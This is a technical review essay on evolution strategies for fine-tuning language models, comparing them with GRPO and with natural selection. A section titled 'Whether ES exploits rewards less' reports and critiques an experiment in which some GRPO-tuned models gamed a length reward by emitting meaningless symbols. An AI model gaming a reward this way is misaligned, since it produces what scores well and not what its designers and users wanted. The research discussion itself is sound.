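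The paper concludes that ES with 30 copies already makes the largest possible improvement per step, but this holds only if the learning rate stays the same. In the example, ten times as many copies would allow a learning rate ten times as high, and the gain would then be 0.75 points per update instead of 0.075. The paper's own appendix shows that, at the best learning rate, the gain from one step is proportional to the population size.

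This takes away much of the puzzle. Ten times the gain for ten times the tests means that, in this model, each test contributes equally in a small population and in a large one. A large population buys fewer, longer steps, which is useful to someone who has 1,440 processor cores to keep busy, as OpenAI did. Someone with a few graphics processors can take many short steps instead. (The appendix also predicts that progress stops once the slope becomes too gentle to pay for the sideways movement. More copies or a lower learning rate would both help, which may be why the digit network that stalled with 10,000 copies recovered with 50,000.)

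Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, however. Over a run of 500 updates, ES tests only 15,000 directions, so even if the gradient never changed, the sum of all the updates would have a cosine of only about 0.0015 with it. The sideways movement doesn't undo the progress because C is small enough. If a 7-billion-parameter model curved in every direction as sharply as it does in its steepest few, C would be enormous and 30 copies would be far too few. The proposals about low dimension and low curvature explain why C might not be that large, so they complement the averaging account. The idea that ES finds copies better than the current model fails for the part of training in which no copy is better.

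### Why the larger noise trained better

Reducing σ from 0.001 to 0.00025 or 0.0001 produced some copies that beat the current model, but training on Sudoku made much less progress. The z-scores keep the update the same length whatever σ is, so the smaller noise must have given worse update directions.

The cause is that the reward is jagged. When the researchers moved a model along a straight line in parameter space, its Sudoku score rose and fell over distances much shorter than a normal perturbation, probably because a tiny change in the parameters can alter one word of an answer and everything after it. Qiu and colleagues had already suggested that ES works by smoothing a jagged reward, though they said direct evidence was still missing.

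Each model gives the same answers every time, but 30 scattered copies sample the jitter effectively at random, and Dailey and colleagues treat it as measurement noise. Suppose the jitter has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and that, at σ = 0.001, the slope also produces a spread of 0.5 points. Ignoring curvature, the correlation between a copy's score and how far uphill it lies is then 0.71. At σ = 0.0001, the slope produces a spread of only 0.05 points while the jitter stays the same size, so the correlation drops to 0.10 and the expected progress falls by a factor of seven.

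With a very large σ, curvature causes a similar problem. Some copies land in more sharply curved directions than others, and the resulting differences in their scores hide the slope. The best σ is the one at which jitter and curvature contribute equally to the spread of the scores. An intermediate σ did best in a comparison after 300 updates on Sudoku, as this predicts.

The best σ tends to produce only copies that are worse than the current model, because curvature can lower all their scores together by much more than it spreads them apart. If the curvature is equal in k directions, the shared drop is √(k/2) times as large as the spread that curvature causes, or about 22 times for 1,000 directions. ES can tolerate a very large shared drop as long as the spread stays moderate, because the z-scores remove the drop. With equal curvature in 100 directions and a gentle slope, the average copy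 at the best σ would be about five standard deviations worse than the current model. The best of 30 copies is usually only about two standard deviations above the average, so it would still be worse than the current model.

### A new paradigm or a noisy gradient

Dailey and colleagues' mathematics does not support the conclusions they draw from this. They call the mechanism previously unknown, different from gradient descent and from other evolutionary methods, and a "paradigm shift" in the sense of the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

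In their model, the expected update points along the gradient. Jitter and curvature make the expected step shorter but do not turn it, and everything else in the update averages zero. This is a description of gradient ascent with a great deal of noise. Since the model assumes constant curvature, the smoothed objective even has the same slope as the reward itself. (On the real, jagged reward, "the gradient" has to mean the slope of the smoothed objective.)

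Thirty copies are too few to estimate the gradient accurately, and the argument that something new is happening starts from this fact. But a very inaccurate estimate can still be unbiased, and Zhang and colleagues had already shown with noisy SGD in their digit study that such an estimate can be enough to learn from.

Some of the other ideas are older too. Dailey and colleagues cite work from 1992 onwards on the trade-off between measurement noise and curvature. In 2002, Beyer and Schwefel gave a small example of the paradox, in which four offspring are each worse than the parent but their mean is better.

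The new finding seems to be that a real language model can keep improving for long stretches of training while none of its perturbed copies beats it, and that the best noise scale σ tends to be one at which this happens. Anyone who monitors an ES run by checking whether some copies beat the current model would turn σ down and make the training worse.

A stronger claim would require a case where noisy gradient ascent fails and ES succeeds. One could look for one by repeating Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the 60,000-parameter digit network, where, with 16 copies, the noise is about 60 times as long as the signal.

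### How far other groups have confirmed this

The Countdown results and the worse-copies finding both come from Cognizant AI Lab, and six of the eight researchers who reported the second had also worked on the first. The proposed explanations are not independent either, since Gan and Liang both co-authored the Countdown paper.

Dailey and colleagues disclose that generative AI tools supplied "critical ingredients" for their proofs, which they say they reviewed. But the mathematics has some outside support. Dailey and colleagues note that Hoy and colleagues (2026) independently derived the same formulas for the average and variance of the update, and the ratio of 15,000 agrees with the accuracy formula that follows from much older work.

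Other groups have also studied ES for language models, including the team behind *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. In *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examine what the tuned models lose. The closest to a check on population size is *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, by Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), which shares no authors with either Cognizant paper. They found that larger language models need smaller populations. A count of parameters would predict the opposite, but the result makes sense if larger pretrained models have a smaller total curvature relative to their slope. Measuring both quantities in models of several sizes would test that directly.

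## How models tuned by evolution strategies differ from those tuned by reinforcement learning

Two language models can get the same test score and still be quite different, because the score covers only the task that training rewarded. In 2026, three groups compared models tuned by ES and GRPO on more than the score and found large differences. If ES is a noisy gradient method, many of these differences should come from the noise.

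### Similar scores

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks with 200 training problems each: Countdown, mathematics problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. ES used 30 copies, with σ = 0.0015 and α = 0.00075. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training on each task separately.

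| Task | Untuned | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The longer ES runs had the highest accuracy in every comparison, but the researchers estimate that these runs used 11 times as much computation as GRPO, and the shorter ones 3.7 times as much. So the table is stronger evidence that the two methods reach similar accuracy than that ES is better.

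Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got a slightly less favourable result for ES in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. GRPO beat ES in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, tuned with Qiu and colleagues' ES code, solved 15.2% of Countdown puzzles, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had reported. The same model tuned with GRPO solved 37.6%. The first GRPO implementation that Qiu and colleagues tried had reached 14.5% at best, so it was a weak baseline for this model.

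### Nearly all of the distance is noise

Hoy and colleagues trained one model with ES and another with GRPO, starting with the Countdown task. After Countdown, the ES model was at a distance of 87.28 from the original model in parameter space, and the GRPO model was at a distance of 1.00. The researchers then trained both models on the other three tasks in turn. At each stage, the ES model had moved 87 to 107 times as far as the GRPO model.

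After training on Countdown, ES had changed 96% of the weights by more than 0.00001, while GRPO had changed 12% by that much. Part of this difference arises because GRPO moved the model a shorter distance from its starting point, which leaves more weights below any fixed threshold. But evenly scattered noise of the same length as GRPO's change would have pushed about 53% of the weights past the threshold, so GRPO's change was also concentrated in fewer weights.

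The distance ES travels follows from the way it builds an update. Each update is α times the average of N noise vectors, weighted by z-scores. The squares of the z-scores add up to N by construction, so in a direction that doesn't affect the reward, one update is a random step with variance α²/N. Adding this up over d directions gives a squared length of α²d/N. Each update draws fresh noise, so successive steps are almost perpendicular, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up. After T updates, the expected squared distance is

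α²dT/N

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4,022,468,096, a single update has a length of about 8.7. A hundred perpendicular updates move the parameters about 87 from their starting point, compared with 870 if every update pointed in the same direction. Hoy and colleagues switched tasks every 100 ES updates, so their four measurements test the formula at four values of T.

| ES updates | Predicted distance | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
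|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction has no parameters fitted to the data and does not include the reward, so an ES run with randomly shuffled rewards would have moved the weights about as far while learning nothing. A population's genes can also change by chance alone, which biologists call genetic drift. Qiu and colleagues had already noticed that the weight changes in most of their Countdown models looked almost like a random walk.

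In separate runs of 500 updates, squared distance grew at 96.4% of the predicted rate for the Qwen model and 102.4% for a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. Hoy and colleagues infer that ES wanders through an almost flat landscape. I think the fit only rules out strong curvature in most directions, because that would have pulled the weights back. There could still be slight curvature in each of billions of directions, adding up to a large total, and the total determines how much worse the perturbed copies are than the current model.

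The formula fails for the normalisation weights, which rescale the signals between layers. In the Llama model, most of these moved quickly at first and then stopped. Hoy and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature, which is plausible, but rounding might contribute. One set of normalisation weights in the Qwen model did not move at all in 500 updates. A random walk would have moved them, but a coarse number format could round such small steps away.

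### Whether the two methods find the same solution

Hoy and colleagues tested whether the final ES and GRPO models lie in separate regions of low error, with poor models in between, by mixing the two models' weights in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. Performance changed smoothly on all four tasks, and some mixtures outperformed both original models. Testing three mixtures could miss a narrow region of poor models, but the results make a wide one very unlikely.

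The two methods had nevertheless moved the models in almost perpendicular directions. The cosine between their total changes was 0.0001 after Countdown and 0.00027 after all four tasks. To explain both findings, Hoy and colleagues propose that ES and GRPO make much the same small useful movement, and that ES adds a long random walk that hardly affects task performance. The line between the two models would then run mostly along directions that have little effect on performance.

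The paper's measurements don't quite fit this explanation. If the ES change after Countdown were GRPO's change plus perpendicular noise, its cosine with GRPO's change would be 1.00/87.28, or about 0.011. The measured cosine is over a hundred times smaller. ES gained as much accuracy as GRPO but moved less than 0.01 along the direction of GRPO's change, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. The overlap is still real, because two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of only about 0.000016.

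The paper treats the measured cosine as support for its theory, which predicts a cosine on the order of √(r/d), where r is the number of directions that matter. The measurement fits if r is about 100, but that figure is a rough estimate, and the formula ignores the lengths of the two changes even though the researchers had measured them.

The gap has two possible explanations. Most of GRPO's movement may itself be irrelevant to the reward, in which case a shared useful part only 0.09 long would produce the measured overlap. Or ES and GRPO may improve the model through different useful directions, which would make their solutions different in a stronger sense than the random-walk account allows. Comparing GRPO runs that differ only in their random seeds would help distinguish the two. If the changes from those runs are also nearly perpendicular to each other, GRPO's own noise probably explains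 the gap.

### What the models forget

A model that learns a new task can lose older abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Abdi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Under ES, the Countdown score had almost levelled off by 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO.

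The timing suggests that the noise is responsible. Once the model has learned the task, further updates bring little benefit, but the random walk continues at the same rate. Abdi and colleagues blamed the size and density of the ES changes, but showed only that both grew as the HellaSwag score fell.

Hoy and colleagues found milder and more mixed effects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their ES model's score fell at each of the four training stages, from 77.5% to 73.8% overall, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. The MMLU result deserves more weight because MMLU has 14,042 questions. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a change of a point or two could easily be chance.

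ES also did worse than GRPO at preserving the models' skill at the first task, Countdown, as they learned the others. Over three runs with the Qwen model, the average Countdown score fell from 74.5% to 64.9% under ES and rose from 69.2% to 70.5% under GRPO. In a single run with the Llama model, the score fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. These ES runs used 100 updates per task. With 300 per task, the Qwen model lost much more of what it had learned earlier.

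Changes in the weights matter only through their effect on behaviour. Hoy and colleagues measured this effect by how far training shifted the model's probabilities for its next word. For each run, they divided the average shift on the other three tasks by the shift on the task being trained. The ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO. This is consistent with the forgetting scores, but it adds little evidence because the ES ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41 over only three runs.

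In August 2026, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* objected that the evidence of Abdi and colleagues came from one model, one small training set and one test of abilities the model already had. A model might do badly on HellaSwag because it has overfitted 200 Countdown puzzles. The paper reports training three models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and a fourth on harder mathematics. The ES models ended 41 to 44 times as far from the original as the GRPO models, but mostly kept their performance on tasks they were not trained on.

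Overfitting alone would not explain the difference between the methods, because Abdi and colleagues gave GRPO the same 200 examples and it did not forget. The length of the random walk may better explain why the studies disagree. The typical change to a single weight is a more useful comparison here than a distance ratio, because the ratio also depends on how far GRPO moved.

| Study | Typical change per weight under ES | Older abilities |
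|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | mostly kept |
| Hoy and colleagues, after one task | 0.0014 | MMLU down 0.5 points |
| Abdi and colleagues, after 500 updates | about 0.0020 | HellaSwag down about 10% |
| Hoy and colleagues, after four tasks | 0.0027 | MMLU down 3.7 points |

The first row is estimated from the published spread of weight changes. The others follow from the random-walk formula, and the third assumes that Abdi and colleagues kept the original learning rate as well as the code. The models and tests differ too much for a proper comparison, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was presumably more fragile than the 4-billion one. Still, the study that found almost no forgetting is also the one in which the weights changed least. Its researchers acknowledge that models that must learn one task after another remain a concern.

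The same paper argues that large movement need not matter because only a sparse set of larger changes produces the gains. For its 7-billion-parameter model, 93% of the nonzero changes were no larger than 0.0015, and undoing them left most of the gains in place. But a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.00083 would also put 93% of its values in that range, and it comes close to the published percentages at the two other thresholds. A random walk would therefore produce this sparsity. The survival of the gains is more interesting, but it would be stronger evidence about the larger changes if the experiment had included a comparison that kept a random 7% of the changes.

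### How many problems a model can solve at all

If someone can check a model's answers, they can let it try a problem many times and keep a correct attempt, so the model only needs to be right once. Earlier studies found that GRPO can make the first attempt more likely to be correct but make it less likely that any of many attempts is, because it concentrates the model's probability on a few ways of answering.

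*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* compared the two methods using roughly equal computation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 32 attempts. These figures are averages over six tests for the first three models and over four mathematics tests for the last.

| Model | One attempt: original | GRPO | ES | 32 attempts: original | GRPO | ES |
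|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO was better on the first attempt for every model, and ES was better over 32 attempts. The paper concludes that ES gives broader coverage of reasoning problems, and it cites a similar finding by Hayes and colleagues from the same year.

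But the gains over the original model are small, and some do not measure reasoning. GPQA, one of the six tests, consists of difficult science questions with four possible answers. Random guessing would get almost every question right at least once in 32 attempts, so a high score mainly shows that a model varies its answers. GPQA accounts for nearly half of the Llama model's gain over the original. Guessing helps much less on the harder mathematics tests, where the ES model solved only one more problem than the original on each of three tests and no additional problems on the fourth.

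The two methods also improved the models by different amounts. On GSM8K itself, GRPO raised the smallest model's first-attempt score from 70.3% to 78.1%, while ES raised it to 73.2%. A model that has learned less has had less opportunity to narrow its answers. Comparing ES with an earlier GRPO checkpoint that had the same first-attempt score would remove this problem. That comparison is very unlikely to turn the small ES gains into losses, but it might shrink the gap between ES and GRPO.

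The paper also gives a mathematical reason for broader coverage. Suppose one perturbed copy solves a problem 10% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. One attempt from each succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Two attempts from a single model that succeeds 30% of the time give 51%. A varied population covers more than a uniform one with the same average. But ES discards its population and keeps one model. The theorem assumes that the update passes enough of the advantage on to that model, and this assumption is the part of the argument that most needs proof.

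### Whether ES exploits rewards less

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. Qiu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that ES is less prone to it than reinforcement learning, and their poster for a 2026 conference still lists reward hacking among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning. If the claim held generally, it would matter for how drives form, but the evidence for it is one small experiment.

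In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was tuned to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. The model was trained on two prompts, the sum 3 + 5 and a question about whether penguins can fly, and tested on eight, including a request for a primary colour. A run counted as hacking when the model produced short strings of meaningless symbols.

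GRPO can include a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from the original model's behaviour. With β at 0 or 0.01, some GRPO runs hacked the reward by producing meaningless symbols, but Qiu and colleagues reported no hacking with β at 0.0167 or 0.0464. ES never hacked the reward, even without such a penalty, and earned similar rewards. With its larger noise setting, ES earned an average reward of 0.919, compared with 0.911 for GRPO with β = 0.0167, and the ES model's behaviour departed only about half as far from the original.

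The researchers ran each setting four times and tried three noise scales for ES. Even if we pool all 12 ES runs, finding no hacking is compatible with a true hacking rate of about one in five. The researchers do not say how many GRPO runs hacked, and they left the hacked runs out of GRPO's averages.

A bigger problem is that hacking scored no higher than answering correctly. For the sum 3 + 5, the answer "8" received full marks, and so did any other single character. The experiment therefore tests which of several equally rewarded answers a method reaches. People who worry about reward hacking mostly worry about cases where cheating scores higher than doing the task, and this test has none. By contrast, the Atari exploits that *Back to Basics* reported did raise the score.

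Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that GRPO picks each word at random during training, so it sometimes produces a meaningless symbol, gets a high reward for it and becomes more likely to produce it again. Their ES copies always gave their most probable answer, so a copy could be rewarded for an odd symbol only if that symbol was its first choice. The second is that ES optimises the smoothed objective, which averages reward over nearby weights, and the weights near a hacked solution usually score poorly. The experiment provides no separate evidence for this second explanation, and the averaging would not penalise a hack that survived small changes to the weights.

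No one seems to have published an independent repeat of the conciseness test. The three 2026 comparisons of ES with GRPO rewarded correct answers and did not test for reward hacking. Hoy and colleagues did check the related claim that ES changes the model's behaviour less than GRPO does. It held on the first task, where the shift was 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO on the usual scale. But when they trained on several tasks in turn, ES generally caused larger shifts than GRPO on the tasks not being trained at the time.

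### Telling noise from a different objective

The distance and density of ES changes come from the noise, because the random-walk formula predicts the distance from the noise alone. Forgetting probably comes from the noise too. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model along its ES direction and along random directions, its general abilities declined in much the same way. Breadth and resistance to hacking could come from the noise, from the smoothed objective or from the way each method tries out answers.

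Hoy et al. and Qiu et al. both set α to half of σ, so raising σ lengthened the random walk and widened the smoothing at the same time. The existing experiments therefore cannot separate the effects of the noise from those of the objective. Varying either α or σ while holding the other fixed would separate them.

One could test whether the noise causes forgetting by raising the population from 30 to 300 while keeping α, σ and the number of updates fixed. The objective and the expected progress per update would stay the same, but the distance after 100 updates would drop from 87 to about 27. If the noise is the cause, most of the forgetting should disappear. One could also average the weights of separate ES runs, since their random walks partly cancel. Hoy and colleagues already have three runs of the Qwen model, and averaging them after the first task would cut the distance to about 50 without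 any new training.

One could test whether the smoothed objective affects breadth or hacking by varying σ while holding α, N and T fixed, so that the random walk would still cover a distance of 87. Since σ also affects how fast the model learns, the comparison should be between models with equal scores. Any remaining difference would be evidence that the smoothed objective has an effect.

A third experiment would add a random vector of length 8.7 to every GRPO update, much as Zhang and colleagues added noise to SGD in their digit study. If this noisy GRPO forgot as much as ES and covered as many problems, the noise would be enough to explain both the forgetting and the coverage. To test reward hacking, the experiment would also need a reward that meaningless answers can earn in full, and ES copies that sample their words at random as GRPO does. Otherwise, a difference in hacking might only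 reflect how often each method tries a meaningless answer.

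## How the update compares with natural selection

If natural selection also follows a gradient, the proof that ES estimates one doesn't settle whether ES is a form of selection. In one standard theory, a population's average traits climb a gradient, by almost the same calculation that underlies ES. But biologists usually recognise selection by what happens to individuals and their descendants, and ES fits that criterion poorly.

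### Variation, heredity and differential reproduction

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection without referring to genes. It occurs when the individuals in a population vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and the differences are heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, uses a similar list to argue that evolution does not depend on what the individuals are made of, and that neural networks could evolve. A population of perturbed copies of a network could therefore, in principle, undergo natural selection.

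The copies vary, but the algorithm deletes them all after each update, whatever their reward. Salimans and colleagues borrowed the word "fitness" for this reward, but in biology an individual's fitness is its expected number of descendants, which here is zero for every copy.

The update does not meet the heredity condition, even though each copy resembles its parent, the current network. Biologists measure heritability by asking whether parents with more of a trait have offspring with more of it. All the copies in an update have the same parent, so there are no other parents to compare it with.

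We could instead treat all N copies as joint parents of the next network, each contributing according to its reward. This gives a kind of differential reproduction but still no heredity, because the next round's copies all come from the same average and resemble a successful copy no more than they resemble its rivals. Many naturalists of Darwin's time believed inheritance blended the parents in this way, and in 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute a favourable variation until it disappeared. ES blends all the copies into one network at every update, so the variation in each round comes only from newly added noise.

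The current network's history looks like descent, since each version comes from the one before and small improvements accumulate over thousands of updates. But the same is true of a network trained with SGD. There is also only one line of descent, and it continues however badly the current network performs, because no other network can replace it.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that populations can be Darwinian to different degrees. His criteria include how much variation there is, how faithfully offspring inherit it, and how much reproductive success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. ES has plenty of variation, and a copy's reward depends largely on its own parameters. But no copy has successors of its own that inherit its particular differences, so ES is at best a marginal case of a Darwinian population.

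### Selection as a covariance

The case for kinship is much stronger if we ignore individuals and follow only the population's average. George Price published an equation for this in 1970. Let z be a trait, such as height or the value of one parameter, and let w be an individual's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number. An individual with w = 2 counts double in the next generation, and one with w = 0 does not count at all. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the new average of the trait is therefore E(wz). The old average was E(z). Since w averages 1, the difference is E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of a covariance:

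change in average z = Cov(w, z)

If offspring differ from their parents, for instance because of mutation, the equation has a second term, E(wΔz), where Δz is the difference between offspring and parent.

The ES update is a covariance too. In the earlier two-parameter example, the covariance between the copies' rewards and parameters is (−0.0125, −0.05), which is σ² times the ES estimate.

We can even turn that update into a generation of breeding. The rewards were around −5, and nothing can have −5 offspring, so suppose that a copy with reward F leaves 10 + F offspring identical to itself. The four copies then average 4.97 offspring each. The population's average moves by the covariance divided by 4.97, from (1, 1) to (0.9975, 0.9899). An ES with a learning rate of about 0.002 would land on the same point. (Using a number other than 10 would change only the length of the step.)

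The match also holds at the settings people use for language models. With z-scored rewards and α at half of σ, the update equals the change due to selection in a population where each copy's relative fitness is 1 plus half its z-score. A copy one standard deviation above the average would have 1.5 times the average number of offspring, and a copy one standard deviation below would have half the average. Only copies more than two standard deviations below the average, about 2% of a normal distribution, would need a negative number of offspring, which is impossible.

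In the Price equation, an individual with below-average fitness (w) moves the population's average traits away from its own, just as one with above-average fitness moves them closer. This weakens the objection that ES learns from its failures while selection merely discards them. The objection still holds in part, because real fitness cannot fall below zero. In a GA that keeps the best 5% of its networks, all the others have w = 0, so how badly a network failed makes no difference, whereas in ES it affects the update.

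With a high enough learning rate, ES can also move outside the range of its copies. In the toy example with two copies, raising α from 0.001 to 0.02 would have moved the network twice as far as the better copy. Selection alone cannot do this, because the average of the survivors always lies within the range of the original population.

### Lande's equation

In the 1970s Russell Lande derived an equation that turns the covariance into a gradient. Suppose that a trait has a normal distribution with average z̄ and variance V, and that W is the expected number of offspring for each value of the trait. Relative fitness is W divided by its average, W̄, so selection changes the average trait by Cov(W, z)/W̄. For a normal distribution, Cov(W, z) equals V times the slope of W̄ with respect to z̄. This is the identity behind ES, with a population in place of the cloud of copies. It gives

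change in average z = V · ∇W̄ / W̄ = V · ∇ln W̄

where the last step uses the rule for the slope of a logarithm. If every parameter has variance σ² and reward plays the part of offspring, the right-hand side is σ²∇J/J. As long as the average reward is positive, this points in the same direction as the expected ES update.

So the population also climbs a smoothed objective, because it responds to the average fitness of its members rather than the fitness of its average member. Grimmer notes that the same smoothing underlies the evolution strategies of Wierstra and colleagues and of Salimans and colleagues. Lehman and colleagues had used the difference between the smoothed objective J and the unsmoothed objective F to distinguish ES from a method that follows the slope at one point, but in Lande's theory that difference makes ES more like natural selection.

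In a real population, V usually differs between traits, and the population can respond to selection only in traits that vary. Suppose the variance in the two-parameter example were 0.01 in x and 0.0001 in y. Before the division by average fitness, the gradient of (−2, −8) would then move the average by −0.02 in x and −0.0008 in y, even though the slope is four times as steep in y. ES avoids this imbalance by giving every parameter the same variance.

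Lande's result is also an idealisation of biology. It requires traits to be normally distributed. Its simple gradient form also requires that an individual's fitness does not depend on who else is in the population, which is often false for animals that compete for mates or food.

### The same equation for ordinary training

The Price equation fits a great deal besides selection. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to write many kinds of learning in one form:

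Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is a force, usually the gradient, and M is a matrix that rescales it. The term b covers momentum and similar effects, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits. In plain gradient descent, it is the learning rate, which is the same for every parameter. Frank's list of special cases includes natural selection, SGD and large-scale ES. He describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change" and says it is not an empirical hypothesis. If SGD fits the formula as well as ES does, the formula is no reason to think ES is closer to natural selection than SGD is.

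Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to GRPO. Their population consists of prompts paired with possible answers, and a pair's relative fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In a separate test, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint if the training hints had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time.

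They compare this with the foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness in 1959, which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. Hint-following spread in a similar way because it was correlated with correct answers. The Price equation tracked the change with a final error below 0.033 in every condition. Because the equation holds by definition for a fixed trait, this mainly checks the sampling. But the experiment does show that a policy gradient method can have side effects like those of selective breeding without testing any perturbed copies of the network.

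### Variation that runs out and lineages that compete

An ES update matches a generation of breeding for only one generation, because selection changes a population's variance as well as its average, while the 2017 ES starts every round with the same variance. Suppose that the logarithm of fitness is −x² − 4y² and that a population starts with a variance of 0.01 in both traits. By a formula that Grimmer gives for populations without mutation, the reciprocal of the variance grows by 2 per generation in x and by 8 in y. After 100 generations, the variance has fallen to 0.0033 in x and 0.0011 in y, so the population responds to a slope in y only a ninth as strongly as it did at first. Mutation can restore the variance, but Frank notes that this may take a while.

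Some other evolution strategies do adjust their variation. The best known, CMA-ES, learns to use less noise in sharply curved directions and more in gently curved ones. Grimmer argues that this makes it less natural, because biological mutation does not depend on what worked before. The 2017 ES does not adjust its noise, so it is closer to nature in this respect.

Mutation can also undo the gains from selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to show that average fitness is guaranteed to rise only when mutation rates are very low. The language models that Dailey and colleagues tuned are an extreme case, since every perturbed copy was worse than its parent for much of the training. In ES, the parent doesn't compete with its copies. If it did, it would have out-reproduced all of them during that time.

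Grimmer shows how a gradient method could simulate evolution. In an asexual population, no genes pass between family lines, so we can divide the population into parts that evolve separately and follow just one. Selection moves that part's average up the gradient of log fitness, with the part's variance as the learning rate. Mutation keeps increasing this variance, so we regularly switch to following a smaller part of it, chosen at random, which makes the average jump. The variance of these jumps has to equal the variance we removed. If the learning rate is constant, this is the variance that mutation adds in each generation.

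SGD with noise of that size therefore describes one line of descent, provided that its steps are small compared with the curvature of the landscape. Grimmer concludes that SGD and many of its relatives become "scientifically valid simulations of Darwinian evolution" once they have the right noise. This applies to gradient methods in general, so it gives ES no advantage over SGD. An ES that uses z-scores might not even qualify, because z-scores make the effective learning rate depend on the local slope, which the proof does not allow.

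A single line of descent is also not a population. To recover the population, Grimmer has to simulate many lines and weight each by its accumulated fitness. If one line's average fitness is 1% higher than another's for 500 generations, its size relative to the other's grows about 145-fold. A single training run has no such competition between lines, whether it uses ES or SGD.

### Mutation and acceptance

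Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simpler procedure, in which a mutant either replaces its parent or is discarded. The procedure creates the mutant by adding normally distributed noise to all of a network's weights. If the mutant's loss is no higher than the parent's, the mutant replaces the parent. If its loss is higher, it may still replace the parent, with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the increase, at a rate set by a parameter β.

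For small mutations, they proved that the network follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise with variance σ² per weight at each step. The noise averages out over many runs, leaving only gradient descent. In simulations, they also found this correspondence with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

At its strictest setting, the procedure never accepts a rise in the loss, which was the Berlin students' rule in 1964. On an even slope, it accepts half the mutants, and these lie 0.8σ downhill on average. Counting each rejection as a step of zero, the average step is about 0.4σ down the gradient. The rule therefore follows the gradient on average, even though it does no averaging and has no formula for a gradient. This agrees with Schwefel's 1965 finding for small steps.

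Natural selection and SGD have different noise, although people often take results like this to mean that the two are equivalent. Suppose that every training example pulls two parameters the same way, both up or both down, and that these pulls cancel over the whole dataset. SGD will always move the two parameters together, because its noise comes from the examples it happens to draw. Mutation moves them independently, and acceptance doesn't link them, since neither parameter affects the total loss. The step size can also differ, because SGD takes longer steps where the slope is steeper, while under the strictest rule the average step has the same length on any slope.

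The procedure is also an odd model of biology because there is always exactly one successor, so no variant ever leaves more offspring than another. It can also describe a whole population if mutations are so rare that each either spreads to every member or dies out before the next arises. That is a recognised approximation, but many real populations carry many variants at once. Whitelam and colleagues themselves say that more complicated schemes, including those with populations of communicating networks, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

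A deeper problem is that such a proof would work for almost any rule that prefers better mutants. The mutations favour no direction, and when they are tiny, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step has to lie along the gradient. By this standard, nearly all optimisers are equivalent to gradient descent and to each other, even those that engineers have good reason to distinguish. The argument no longer applies to larger mutations, because curvature also affects which mutants succeed.

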